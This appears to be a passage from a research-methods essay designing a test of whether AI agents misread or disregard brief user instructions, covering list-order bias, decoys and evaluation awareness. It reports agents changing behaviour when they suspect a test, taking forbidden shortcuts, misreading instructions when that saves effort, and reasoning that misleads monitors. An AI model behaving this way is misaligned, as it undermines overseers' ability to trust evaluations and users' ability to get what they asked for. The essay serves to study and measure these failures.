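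A robot may also choose the right cup but fail to pick it up. Zhao and colleagues give half the score for bringing the gripper close to the right object and half for lifting it. One of their policies, GR00T N1.7, reached the right object relatively often but rarely lifted it, so a test that recorded only completed tasks would have made it look much worse at following instructions than it was. In the proposed scene, the main result is which cup the robot reaches for.

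The other two tasks need a similar competence check. Before the main test, the agent should show that it can buy each kettle when told exactly which one, and delete each file when given its name. If it can't do this for some option, its mistakes with that option are weak evidence of how it interprets instructions.

### List order

Language models often choose by position. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product on a list by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku disfavoured it by 35.4 points. When the researchers matched the products, 13 of 17 models were still sensitive to order, and most of those preferred the second product. These models are old now, but *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a similar split. Given two neutral descriptions of software tools, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials,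 and Claude picked it in 21%.

Order matters most when the agent has few other reasons to choose one option. One OpenAI model in *Advertising to Agents* preferred the first tool by 72 points when the descriptions were identical, but showed no preference for it when a stated limit ruled out one of the tools. This is a problem for the proposed test because a brief instruction and a changed list may also give the agent few reasons to choose. Order effects could raise the 31% in the worked example without affecting the other three rates, and the subtraction wouldn't remove that increase.

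The researchers should therefore show each list in every possible order (there are six for three kettles) and report the results for each position, because an average can hide the problem. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the other cues were weak. Balancing the order removed this bias from the pooled results, but the paper points out that an agent that always takes the first of two products will then appear to choose each half the time. If the agent's wrong choices follow the order of the list, it is picking arbitrarily rather than interpreting the words. Telling it to ignore position is not a reliable fix, since *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that this didn't remove the bias.

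Tests with people also need to shuffle the options. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and language models choosing songs from a list, and found a stronger position bias in people than in most of the models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, however, describes order effects in people as typically modest. Shuffling the list for each writer and reader takes almost no effort, so researchers can do it without first settling how strong the bias is. They must exclude instructions such as "get the top one", which stop making sense once the order changes.

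### Decoys

A *decoy* is an extra option slightly worse than one product, and it can make that product look more attractive to people. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) includes a test of this effect in language models, which adds an irrelevant third option to a choice between two. If a changed list happens to include a decoy, the agent may switch kettles for a reason unrelated to the instruction.

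Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured how much this matters for Jev, a commercial system that reads a text and gives a probability to each label on a list, such as the possible reasons for a customer's message to a bank. They first gave Jev the right label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third. They balanced the order of the labels and repeated the calls to measure how much Jev's answers varied by chance.

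Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels by more than chance, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Jev's top choice changed for 5% to 6% of the bank messages when the new label was unrelated or merely similar, and for 15% when it was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. Some of these changes were presumably due to chance, since Jev often gives different probabilities when asked the same thing twice. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer drew support away from the wrong answer, which is the reverse of the classic decoy effect in people.

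Adding one label hardly changed accuracy, which stayed between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% without it. Longer lists reduced accuracy more. It fell from 85.3% to 81.4% when unrelated labels brought the total to 255.

Jev sorts texts and doesn't carry out instructions, so these figures can't simply be subtracted from an agent's errors, but they give a rough idea of scale. An irrelevant option would probably cause far less than a 27-point rise, but it might cause a rise of 3 or 4 points. The harmless changes in the proposed test would measure the effect directly for each agent. These changes should produce lists of the same length as the other changes do, and the test should run every list at least twice to show how much the agent's choices vary by chance.

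Rajput and colleagues had Jev judge each option separately by asking it a yes-or-no question about each label. Its answers no longer depended on the other labels, but its accuracy was 8.7 points lower. The method would also fail on instructions such as "get the biggest one", which require comparing the options.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents may behave differently if they think they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Discarding every such run would leave almost none.

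*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much an agent's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which is a different question from how often it suspects one. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied this effect in agents that came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong.

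Even a general statement can affect behaviour, according to a small experiment on newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may partly explain why the result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's.

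In the kettle task, an agent that believed the test was about speed might buy at once, while one that believed it was about permission might ask needless questions. The researchers could run part of the test three times: once unchanged, once telling agents that it measures whether they follow the user's wishes, and once telling them that it measures how quickly they finish. If the rate of wrong choices stayed near 31% in all three runs, agents' suspicions about the test would matter little, but if it ranged from 12% to 40%, the 31% would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

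Realistic materials would help too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* builds its tests from real conversations with identifying details removed, and the kettle lists could come from real shop pages. To check realism, the researchers could ask models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this with their own scenarios in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and the models' accuracy was close to chance.

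An advantage of the proposed test is that an agent given only "get the steel one" and a list of kettles has no obvious sign that anything has changed. An agent that also sees the original list could guess the test's purpose from the difference between the lists, so the design gives the original list to half the agents even when nothing, or nothing important, has changed.

### Telling misreading from disregard

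An agent that buys the small steel kettle for someone who needed a large one may have misread the instruction, or may have understood it and disregarded it. The large gap between 31% and 9% in the worked example points to misreading, because an agent that didn't care what the writer wanted would probably make mistakes with full instructions as well as brief ones. If an agent had passed the competence checks, a high error rate with full instructions and changed lists would suggest disregard.

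Further runs with the brief instruction could separate the two more directly.

| What the researchers do | Result if the agent misreads | Result if the agent disregards |
|---|---|---|
| Add "the user needs at least 1.5 litres" just before the choice | Errors fall from 31% to about 9% | Errors stay near 31% |
| Ask a fresh copy of the agent which kettle the user wants | It names the wrong kettle | It names the right kettle |
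| Make the right kettle harder to buy, for instance by requiring a new account | Errors hardly change | Errors rise |

The first row adapts Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The added line has to fit the writer, since someone who wanted steel for its own sake would need a different line.

The second row is weaker evidence by itself. A right answer to a direct question may not reflect what influenced the agent while it was working, as with Mythos 5 in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues. The first test would help, because an agent that merely failed to think about the user's needs should improve when reminded of them.

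Some agents would fit neither column. Suppose an agent's errors fall to 9% with the added line but rise to 45% when the right kettle is harder to buy. It responds to correction, as a misreading agent would, but it misreads more often when that saves it work. This resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. To detect it, the researchers need tasks in which the wrong option is sometimes easier and sometimes harder than the right one.

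They should also be wary of the agent's explanation. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. A judge who reads that the agent bought the small kettle because "the user clearly prefers steel" could be misled too. The pattern of purchases across the edited runs is better evidence.
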